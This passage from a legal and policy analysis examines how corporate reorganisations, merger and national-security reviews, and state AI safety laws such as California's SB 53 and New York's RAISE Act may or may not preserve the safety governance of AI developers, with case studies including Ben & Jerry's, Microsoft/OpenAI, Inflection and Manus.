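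Magnum said the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with normal practice in the group, as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. It has accused Mittal, the former chair of Ben & Jerry's, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported that Mittal is suing Unilever and alleges a campaign to intimidate her into leaving.

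The directors argue that disqualifying a sitting director is a removal, which only a majority of independent directors could request. The wording of the merger agreement favours them on term limits, because it sets one-year terms but does not cap how often directors can be chosen again. The agreement's definition of an "Ineligible Director" covers only people on the board in 2000 who obstructed or disparaged the merger. Magnum has a better argument about a code of conduct, since the agreement required directors to follow Unilever's code, though not necessarily a new one.

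The spin-off put a new owner in charge just as that owner was rewriting governance rules anyway, but it didn't itself cancel any of these promises. Unilever could have tried the same rules while it still owned the brand, and most of the dispute predates Magnum.

### Who could sue?

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation, a charity funded by Ben & Jerry's, a right to sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him accepting that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue.

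The directors had warned that this reading would make the promises worthless. If they couldn't sue for Ben & Jerry's, only the owner or a chief executive it had appointed could, and neither was likely to sue the owner. They were right about the practical effect, but the clause naming Morgan and Furman supports the judge's reading. It shows that the drafters knew how to give someone outside the group a right to sue and didn't do so for the social mission.

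The two claims that survived in full concern money due under the 2022 settlement, and the directors can pursue them on their own behalf. Castel also let them challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still decide whether Magnum was entitled to disqualify the directors.

Magnum also replaced Unilever as the main defendant. The directors had objected that a company can't free itself of its contractual duties by transferring them to another company without the other party's consent. Substituting a defendant is a procedural step that doesn't necessarily release Unilever, but the directors' main opponent in the case is now a company that didn't exist as a separate business when they signed the settlement.

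Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, found with the help of a search firm. The company also plans to replace the Foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The agreement lets the independent directors in office choose new ones, so the removals, if valid, also removed the people entitled to fill the seats. Its clause on vacancies doesn't cover a board with no independent directors left.

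Ben & Jerry's still speaks out on political issues. It told Food Processing, for *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and campaigned on refugees and reproductive rights. Cohen thinks it has held back criticism when it mattered most. Either way, Magnum now has much more say over which causes the brand takes up.

### Why only one of these disputes reached court

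The Ben & Jerry's directors had a written agreement that a judge could read, and they stood to lose their own seats if the company's owners ignored it. DeepMind's reviewers had advisory roles that DeepMind could end, and the terms of its ethics board were secret. Morgan and Furman, who were named as enforcers, had no power over the clauses in dispute, so naming them doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

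The 2000 agreement proved weak in court, but it gave the directors enough of a case to win a settlement worth about $25 million. The settlement then gave the directors claims of their own. The power to decide something is separate from the right to sue over it. A promise to a wholly owned company is of little use against its owner unless somebody outside the owner's control can enforce it.

Castel's ruling doesn't apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, because OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust have their own rights as shareholders. The ruling is more relevant to a developer that another company owns outright, as SpaceX owns xAI. Even there, it is one trial judge's interpretation of one contract, and many of the directors' allegations remain unproven.

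Magnum can't sell Ben & Jerry's without the brand, so a board that protects the brand will always have something to oversee. But an AI developer's parent can build the next model in a sister company, which the developer's board doesn't oversee. Delay also matters more for an AI developer. Twenty-one months after the second lawsuit began, Castel was still deciding which claims could go forward. A campaign statement may still be worth making after that long, but a ruling that a developer should have withheld a model would come long after the model's release.

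## Which moves do merger and foreign-investment reviews catch?

A government's power to review a deal comes from statute, so unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, it doesn't need a contract that gives it a right to sue. But the statute has to cover the deal. Competition authorities look for deals that join separate businesses, while national-security reviewers mostly look at who is gaining control. Each regime defines control differently, so a reorganisation may need approval in the UK but no filing in the US.

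### US merger filings

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large mergers and share purchases to the FTC and the Justice Department, and normally to wait 30 days before closing. In a 2005 rulemaking, the FTC said that antitrust review of partnerships and other unincorporated businesses should happen when control changes. The filing rules exempt transfers within one group for the same reason.

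Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intraperson transactions*, a deal needs no filing if the buyer and the target are the same "person" because of who holds their voting shares. vLex's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Regulations* defines a person as an ultimate parent together with everything it controls, directly or indirectly. The ultimate parent can be a human being.

FTC staff once applied this to a company, A, that owned all of C and was buying 54.3% of B at the same time as B was buying C. A had to file for its purchase of B, but B didn't have to file for its purchase of C, because A would control both B and C.

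SpaceX's purchase of xAI seems to fit the exemption, because Musk controlled both companies. They closed the deal two days after signing, which left no time for a 30-day wait. They could have filed earlier, using a letter of intent, but the exemption is the simpler explanation.

A special share can take a deal outside the exemption. The rules measure a holding by its power to elect directors, class by class, and treat 50% as control. At Developer D, the trust's special share elects three of the five directors, and the founder's holding company, H, elects the other two:

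Trust: 100% × 3/5 = 60%

H: 100% × 2/5 = 40%

The filing rules therefore treat the trust as D's controller. If D sold its weights to E, H's other subsidiary, the rules would count the two companies as different persons, and a large enough sale would need a filing. But if E trained a new model from scratch, it would acquire nothing from D and would not need to file. Anthropic's trust elects most of its board, so the rules would also treat Anthropic and any company its founders controlled as different persons.

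Control by contract doesn't qualify for the exemption either. In the FTC's *802.30 Question* (2012), a parent controlled one of its companies only through a contractual power to name at least half the directors, and staff concluded that a merger between the two was not exempt. A lender that chose most of a developer's board by contract would also be unable to use the exemption if it tried to absorb the developer.

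### The UK's lower threshold

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer much less than control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability to decide that policy.
- Legal control is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

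Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that moving to a higher level of control over a company can itself count as a merger. The deal must also meet a test based on the target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority normally has four months to act after a deal closes or becomes public. Companies that already have the same controller do not count as separate businesses, so a merger like SpaceX and xAI's would not ordinarily qualify for review.

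Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment, $1 billion in 2019. The CMA had not thought that investment worth investigating at the time, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When it opened its investigation in December 2023, it was too late to review how Microsoft had acquired material influence. The CMA could consider only whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

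### Microsoft's part in November 2023

The CMA opened the case because of Sam Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing it. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed it would hire any who wanted to come.

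The CMA thought Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the board. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about who should join the new board, but they were not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events.

This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it shows how much power a company can have without having control. Although Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote in choosing its members, it helped to defeat the board's most important decision by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. UK law treats that as influence rather than control unless the company can decide policy more generally.

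### Money, computing power and licences

The CMA also examined Microsoft's everyday influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company, but its formal rights were mostly ordinary investor protections. It once had the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit but never used it. After Altman's return, it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and it gave up that right in July 2024.

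Microsoft had more leverage because it had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and OpenAI's demand was growing rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other cloud services. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, apart from AGI.

During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but later pointed to five critical inputs through which Microsoft could put pressure on it, with examples. The CMA removed the details from the published decision as commercially confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence was.

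Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI chose which models to develop, raised money from new investors and agreed a deal with Apple. In January 2025, while the investigation was still open, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

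In March 2025 the CMA concluded that it had no power to review the partnership, because Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. It gave particular weight to the January changes to the partnership's terms. Companies can therefore avoid a finding of control by renegotiating during an inquiry, though in this case the new terms did make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

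The decision covers the partnership only as it stood then. OpenAI's restructuring seven months later gave Microsoft ordinary shares, but the nonprofit still appoints the directors. In a future UK case, the regulator would again have to show that Microsoft had moved from material influence to a higher level of control.

Smaller partnerships have not reached even material influence, the lowest level of control the CMA can review. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) found that Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French developer, did not qualify for review. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral but used the decision to set out how it would assess AI partnerships. Later in 2024, the CMA also declined to take up Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

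### When hiring a team counts as a merger

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company hires a start-up's key staff and pays for a licence to its technology, but doesn't buy the start-up. US merger filing rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets. They treat some exclusive licences as asset purchases, but a non-exclusive licence normally needs no filing, and hiring employees doesn't count as buying assets.

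Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It hired almost the whole team, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the accompanying agreements. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any claims over the hiring, and increased a credit line. Some of the people it had hired would also help Inflection with technical work for a time.

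Microsoft argued that it had bought only "bare assets". It said that employees had decided individually whether to move, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued.

The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about SeaFrance, a ferry company. The court had distinguished taking over a combination of assets that lets a business activity continue from buying equipment and hiring people on the open market. UK law can treat a group of employees and their know-how as an enterprise, even without other assets.

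The team may make up most of an AI developer's business. The CMA reasoned that models go out of date quickly, so the technology keeps its value only if people with the right expertise continue to develop it. Internal documents indicated that the team would continue its earlier plans for consumer products after moving to Microsoft. The agreement on technical help also supported this view, since Inflection needed its former employees to assist their replacements.

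The CMA therefore had jurisdiction, but it cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and rivals could easily copy its distinctive features. The companies met the 25% share-of-supply test on a count that treated ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had gained that influence too long ago to justify a review of the OpenAI partnership, but it still counted towards the test for this deal.

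The Inflection decision would help D's trust only if an unrelated company hired D's whole research team. If E hired the team, two companies already connected through H would be sharing staff, so UK competition law would have no new combination to review.

### Four more deals

Other companies have made similar deals since, some of them with companies that don't train models. Scale AI supplies training data and Groq designs chips. Prices in the table are press figures, except Meta's investment in Scale, which also appears in Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026).

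| Deal | What moved | What stayed | Known reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024, about $2.7 billion | Both founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | The chatbot service and most staff | The US Justice Department, according to press reports in May 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025, $14.3 billion | 49% of the equity without votes, and founder Alexandr Wang | The company, most staff and outside control of the votes | None announced |
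| Google and Windsurf, July 2025, about $2.4 billion | The chief executive, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | The coding product, the brand and most staff, which Cognition then bought | None announced |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025, about $20 billion | The founder, other senior staff and a non-exclusive licence | The company and its cloud service | None announced |

The businesses left behind sometimes still had value. Within days, another company wanted to buy Windsurf's product. Character.AI kept its users but planned to rely more on other companies' models, so a safeguard in its charter would still have applied to the chatbot but would have had less bearing on decisions about training new models.

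Meta's purchase of Scale shares also avoided the US filing rules, because shares that carry no votes for directors don't count as voting securities. An investor can buy 49% or more of a company in such shares without filing. But Meta also hired Scale's founder, who kept his seat on Scale's board. Under the UK's material-influence test, the CMA could consider that relationship as well as the investment, but it isn't known to have opened a case.

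US antitrust law still applies to deals that need no filing, so the agencies can investigate if they learn of one. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using hiring deals to get around merger review. No US court is known to have treated an AI hiring deal as an unlawful merger. The agencies would also have to show harm to competition, and the UK case against Microsoft's deal with Inflection failed because such harm wasn't shown.

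### CFIUS and the UK's security law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment for risks to national security. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters affecting a business, whether or not anyone uses that power. It can come from a large minority of votes, board seats, proxies, contracts or a special share. Important matters include selling the main assets, merging, closing a research site, appointing senior managers and setting rules for confidential technology.

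This definition would cover many of the arrangements that a 50% clause misses. A foreign investor with 40% of a developer's votes and a veto over its research sites could have control without owning a majority. A 2018 law extended coverage to some investments that bring no control, if the American business has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

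CFIUS also has an anti-evasion rule, under which a transaction designed to get around its review can count as a covered transaction, whatever its legal form. That makes it risky for a foreign buyer to split one purchase into several steps. But the rule doesn't cover the reorganisation of a group under American control unless a foreign person gains something from it. If D, H and the founder are all American, CFIUS has no reason to review any of the founder's three steps.

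The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers. Crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of a company's shares or votes can require government approval, even if the same person ultimately owns everything before and after. The Act is therefore one of the few laws that can catch a purely internal reorganisation. A deal that needed approval and didn't get it is legally void.

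Suppose D does the relevant kind of AI work in the UK. H's acquisition of D's ordinary shares at Step 1 would cross all three thresholds. At Step 2, the founder's indirect voting power would rise from 30% to 81%, crossing two of them. The founder would need approval for both steps, unless an exemption applied.

AI is one of 17 sectors in which companies must notify the government, but the definition covers only certain uses, including advanced robotics and cyber security, so it may be unclear whether a developer of general models is covered. In July 2025, after companies complained about seeking approval for transfers that left the ultimate owner unchanged, the government proposed exempting some internal reorganisations from compulsory notification. Whether companies would still have to report all of Step 1 depends on the scope of the exemption, but the government can still call in deals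 that companies didn't have to report.

That power extends to assets, including source code, algorithms and licences to use them. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government could in principle review a licence of D's weights to E if the weights had a sufficient link to the UK. It would still need to find a national-security risk, and a founder's wish to escape a trust is not obviously one.

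### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Its sale to Meta tested whether a company could escape its home country's authority by moving abroad.

According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, developed an early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark. That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations.

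Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, which was on paper a Singaporean company. Press estimates of the price started at about $2 billion. According to Artvoice, Meta said that Manus would have no remaining ties to Chinese investors.

China's commerce ministry said in January that it would check the sale of Manus against rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. On 27 April 2026, a different authority, the foreign-investment security review office, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence, and the office gave no reasons.

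### The legal ground for the order

The order came from the office that administers China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures. These rules, translated in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China. In sensitive sectors, including key technologies and important internet services, investors must report a deal that gives them actual control. An investor can have actual control by holding over half the shares or by having significant influence on a company's personnel, finances or technology.

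If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) said this was the first time China had used the rules to undo a completed deal. China could not have used its export and data rules to do this, because they don't cover who owns a company. Its competition regulator could have reviewed the deal, but would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

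The legal argument is weakest on the phrase "within China", because Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The order prohibited foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a company. Chambers interprets the order as treating the technology, the team and the move to Singapore as one continuous business that had begun in China. Zhou also thinks the authorities focused on the offshore company's Chinese technology and staff rather than on the company itself.

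This reconstruction is plausible, but the office has not confirmed it. The order doesn't specify which companies, people or technology made up the project, or how strong a connection to China was enough. The decision is final under Chinese law, so no court will review the reasoning.

### How China made the order work

China had practical leverage as well as a legal argument. Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the authorities had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. According to Chambers, the commerce ministry said it was not aware of this. If the report is right, moving the company to Singapore had not put its executives beyond China's reach.

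The separation took about four months. By June, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and barred its own staff from using Manus for company projects, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione*. Manus told users in August that it would delete some data created since the sale, though they could back it up and restore it later.

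Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported, citing people close to Manus, that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, all earlier shareholders, had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Meta had promised to end Chinese investors' ties to Manus, but unwinding the acquisition brought those investors back. Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

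Meta had owned Manus for months and had begun to integrate it. An order to restore the earlier situation can return the shares, but it can't make engineers forget what they learned from each other, so it can't guarantee that Meta kept nothing useful.

The Manus case shows that a state can undo the sale of a company that has moved abroad, at least when the state still has influence over the people involved. It doesn't show that the state can stop the move. Chinese authorities are not known to have intervened when Manus left for Singapore in 2025, and acted only after an American company bought it. They may act earlier next time. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that the rules for Chinese businesses that list their shares through offshore companies were tightened around the same time as China acted on the sale. But China's planning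 agency denied telling technology firms to refuse foreign money, according to Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*.

The United States has also intervened in a deal after it closed. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and built TikTok's US business on it. After a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance in August 2020 to give up that business. ByteDance still owned the business four years later, when Congress passed a law requiring the company to sell it or leave the market. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over, with American investors in the majority and ByteDance keeping 19.9%, according to Chambers. China got its result much faster, but gave Meta no public reasons and no chance to appeal.

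### Which regime catches which move?

The answers below assume that the companies are large enough and have the necessary link to the country concerned.

| Move | US merger filing | UK competition review | National-security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parent with the same owners | Normally no | No | UK, unless exempt |
| Founder's votes rise from 30% to 81% without a purchase | Doubtful | Only if the founder has another business | UK |
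| Merger of two companies with the same controller | No, if control comes from voting shares | No | UK, unless exempt |
| Unrelated company hires the team and takes a non-exclusive licence | Normally no | Yes, after Inflection | UK may review the licence; CFIUS and China might act if the buyer is foreign |
| Large stake without votes | No | If it brings material influence | CFIUS or China, if a foreign investor gains enough influence or access |
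| Company moves abroad, then a foreign company buys it | Depends on its US business | Depends on its UK business | China, as with Manus |
| Sister company trains the next model from scratch | No | No | Normally no |

The UK's security law catches the most internal moves, and the US filing rules catch the fewest. None of the regimes reliably catches the founder's third step, building the next model in E.

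Even when regulators review a deal, they ask a different question from the one a safety trust would ask. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it and six other companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Its public-benefit duty stayed with the company when most of its team left for Microsoft, which had signed the same commitments but was not a public benefit corporation. The CMA assessed whether the deal would reduce competition in chatbots and in AI models. It had no legal reason to ask which of Inflection's promises still bound the people who had made the models.

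Security reviewers come closer to protecting a developer's safeguards, because they can attach conditions to a deal and might regard an unsafe model as a threat. They could require a buyer to keep certain security practices or to let outsiders inspect them. But they choose conditions to protect national security, and preserving a trust's right to elect directors may not serve that purpose. A government could approve a deal because it moves a developer's technology away from a foreign investor, even if it also leaves the developer's trust with nothing to oversee.

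## Do AI safety laws follow a developer through a reorganisation?

Merger and security reviews examine a deal once, whereas AI safety laws put continuing duties, such as publishing risk assessments and reporting serious incidents, on the companies that train the most powerful models. A reorganisation raises the question of whether those duties still bind whoever trains and releases the model, and whether anyone must approve the new controller, or at least be told about it, under these laws.

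Three US states have passed AI safety laws, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. California's law does fairly well at keeping a developer's duties in place through a reorganisation, but it doesn't require the developer to disclose who controls it. New York's will require large developers to disclose some of their owners from January 2027. Neither law requires the state to approve a new controller.

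### How California counts a group of companies

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A "large" frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

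A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through other companies. If Developer D had $300 million in revenue and its sister company E had $250 million, their combined $550 million would make D a large frontier developer, and E too if it trains a frontier model. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and each company would have passed that alone.

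SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident still breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek these penalties from it.

SB 53 covers the founder's three steps better than the contract clauses and merger reviews do. D remains the same legal person with the same duties after the holding company H is put above it and after the founder gets more votes in H. When E trains the next model from scratch, it becomes a frontier developer, and the group's revenue makes it a large frontier developer from the start. Under the same rule, SpaceX's revenue counted towards xAI's even before SpaceX bought xAI, because the two were already affiliates.

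E takes on the statutory duties but not the promises in D's framework. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the developer. If D weakened its framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. E can start with a weaker framework and give no justification, because a first framework isn't a modification. If D's framework gave the trust a say over risky releases, E's could leave the trust out.

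The framework must also describe the developer's internal governance. If D's framework gave the trust a role and a reorganisation ended that role, D would therefore probably have to publish a change to the framework. Nothing else in SB 53 comes closer to requiring notice of a new controller, and D could publish the change a month after the reorganisation.

### When the link falls short of control

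The California Legislature didn't define "control" in SB 53, though it has done so elsewhere. California's *Financial Code section 1470* defines an affiliate in almost the same way as SB 53 but refers to another section for the meaning of control. A rule from the FPPC, the state's campaign-finance regulator, is more detailed. It treats a company as another's parent if it holds more than 50% of the votes, but it can also link companies that have the same owners and managers or mix their funds.

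Without such a definition, it's unclear whether SB 53 would link two companies in which the same founder holds 40% of the votes and nobody else holds more than a few per cent. A large investor's revenue might not count either, because a Californian court could decide that a cloud company influences a young developer without controlling it, as the UK's competition authority did with Microsoft and OpenAI. This matters mainly for newer developers with rich backers, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have revenue of their own far above $500 million.

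The special share held by D's trust is meant to protect the public, but it could free both D and E from SB 53's stricter duties. If a court applying SB 53 treated the trust as D's controller, as US merger filing rules do, D and E would not be under common control, because H controls E. Their revenues of $300 million and $250 million would then be counted separately, and each would fall below the threshold. A court could avoid this result by finding that H also controls D in practice. It would have some reason to do so, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

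Another weak point is that SB 53 doesn't specify whether D must count revenue that an affiliate earned before it was sold. If H sells E in January, for example, E earned its previous year's revenue while it was still D's affiliate.

### When the model moves to another company

Suppose D trains a frontier model and then sells the weights to a new company, N. D remains a frontier developer because it trained the model. N has trained nothing, so on a literal reading it isn't a frontier developer, however dangerous the model is. N could offer the model to the public without having a framework or being required to report incidents. D's framework has to cover D's own frontier models, and a model that D has sold is arguably no longer one of them.

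Other parts of SB 53 narrow this gap. Making a model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it, so if D hadn't already released the model, it would have to publish a report no later than the transfer. If N belonged to D's group, though, D could argue that N wasn't a third party.

N might also become a frontier developer by training the model further. SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, which supports covering N. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and N may have used very little.

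A merger is less of a problem. If a buyer's subsidiary merges into D, D survives and keeps its duties. If D merges into N and disappears, N inherits D's debts, including any penalties. SB 53 has no clause on successors, but a court would probably treat N as having trained D's models, because otherwise any developer could shed its duties by merging into an empty company.

The EU's AI Act partly avoids the problem by defining the provider of a general-purpose model as the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If E commissions a model from D and sells it under E's name, E is the provider even though D did all the training. It is less certain that E is the provider if D developed the model for itself and later passed it to E. The definition applies to each company separately and has no special rule for corporate groups.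 The Act also doesn't require a provider to get approval for a new owner.

California has an early chance to fix its definition of a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update that definition and the one for large frontier developers. The department could suggest covering anyone who acquires a frontier model. The legislature would have to make any change itself, because it removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation.

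### What New York will ask about owners

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the computing-power test for large developers with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The Act now has the same $500 million threshold and definitions of affiliate and frontier developer as SB 53, so it shares most of that law's strengths and gaps. One difference is that the New York Act defines "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, which makes it easier to treat several founders as one controller.

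The larger difference is that the amendment requires a disclosure statement. Under the text in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. If the company is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed, the threshold rises to 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the reported information changes materially.

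For a private developer like D, with enough group revenue to count as large, the rule would work like this:

| Event | Does New York get a new statement? |
|---|---|
| H becomes D's parent | Yes, because H is a new owner with more than 5% |
| The founder goes from 30% to 81% of H's votes | Perhaps not, because the founder was already on the list and the Act doesn't explicitly ask for voting power |
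| E trains the next model | Yes, E must file its own |
| D sells a model to N | Yes, because the model has a new owner |
| H lists its shares | Probably, but the new statement needs to name only owners of 50% or more |

The trust might never appear on the list, because its single share is far less than 5% of D. Anthropic's trust is in a similar position. Anthropic is now listed, so it only has to name owners of at least half the company. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general votes but no claim on Anthropic's value, and it is unclear under the Act whether that is a 50% "interest". OpenAI is still private, so it would have to name both its Foundation and Microsoft, which each owned more than a quarter of it after the restructuring. If OpenAI listed its stock, it might not have to name either.

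Listed companies already disclose their large shareholders under securities rules, so the higher threshold loses less information than it seems to. The Act also lets the new AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services prescribe the form and require other information, so the office would not need a new law to ask who elects the directors.

The New York office can't reject an owner, and the Act sets no waiting period before a transfer. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The ban on operating without a current statement may worry developers more than the fine does.

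### The clause on corporate structure in SB 1047

The April 2024 version of an earlier Californian bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if the group's structure met two conditions. It had to have been designed to limit or avoid liability "purposely and unreasonably", and it had to stand in the way of penalties or court orders.

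Legislators kept this clause but reworded it. In the version they passed, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the clause applied only if the affiliated companies themselves had taken the steps to avoid liability and those steps had obstructed recovery. These changes made the clause harder to use, but another widened it by adding damages to the remedies it protected. The bill contains no explanation for the changes. The clause failed only because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) attributed the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered.

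SB 1047 would have given a corporate group's purpose more weight than its bookkeeping. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the Attorney General would have to rely on ordinary law to reach a developer's parent. According to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a Californian court can hold a parent liable only if the companies' interests and ownership are effectively one and treating them as separate would be unjust. Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable* lists factors that can justify treating sister companies as one, including mixing their assets or creating a company to take on another's existing liabilities. A group that keeps separate accounts and holds proper board meetings is much harder to reach this way.

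The omission matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53's penalties are smaller. SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million. A nearly empty subsidiary couldn't pay that, but it could probably pay the $1 million that SB 53 allows.

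Even SB 1047's clause would have done little about D, whose founder wants to escape the trust rather than liability. The clause determined who would pay after a violation but gave nobody a say over who controlled the developer.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety laws should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to models above a certain size or to particular uses of AI. They point to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it. They also think computing power is becoming harder to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

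Their other argument, that rules about models will miss some dangers that come from how a company operates, bears more directly on reorganisations. One of their examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an internal governance mechanism designed to guard against risks. A law aimed at companies could require the developer to disclose this even if its models stayed the same.

One illustrative proposal is to cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the case for using computing power instead, describing it as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Computing power has another advantage when companies reorganise, because the amount used to train a model stays the same whoever owns the model, whereas a company's spending can change as soon as the company splits in two.

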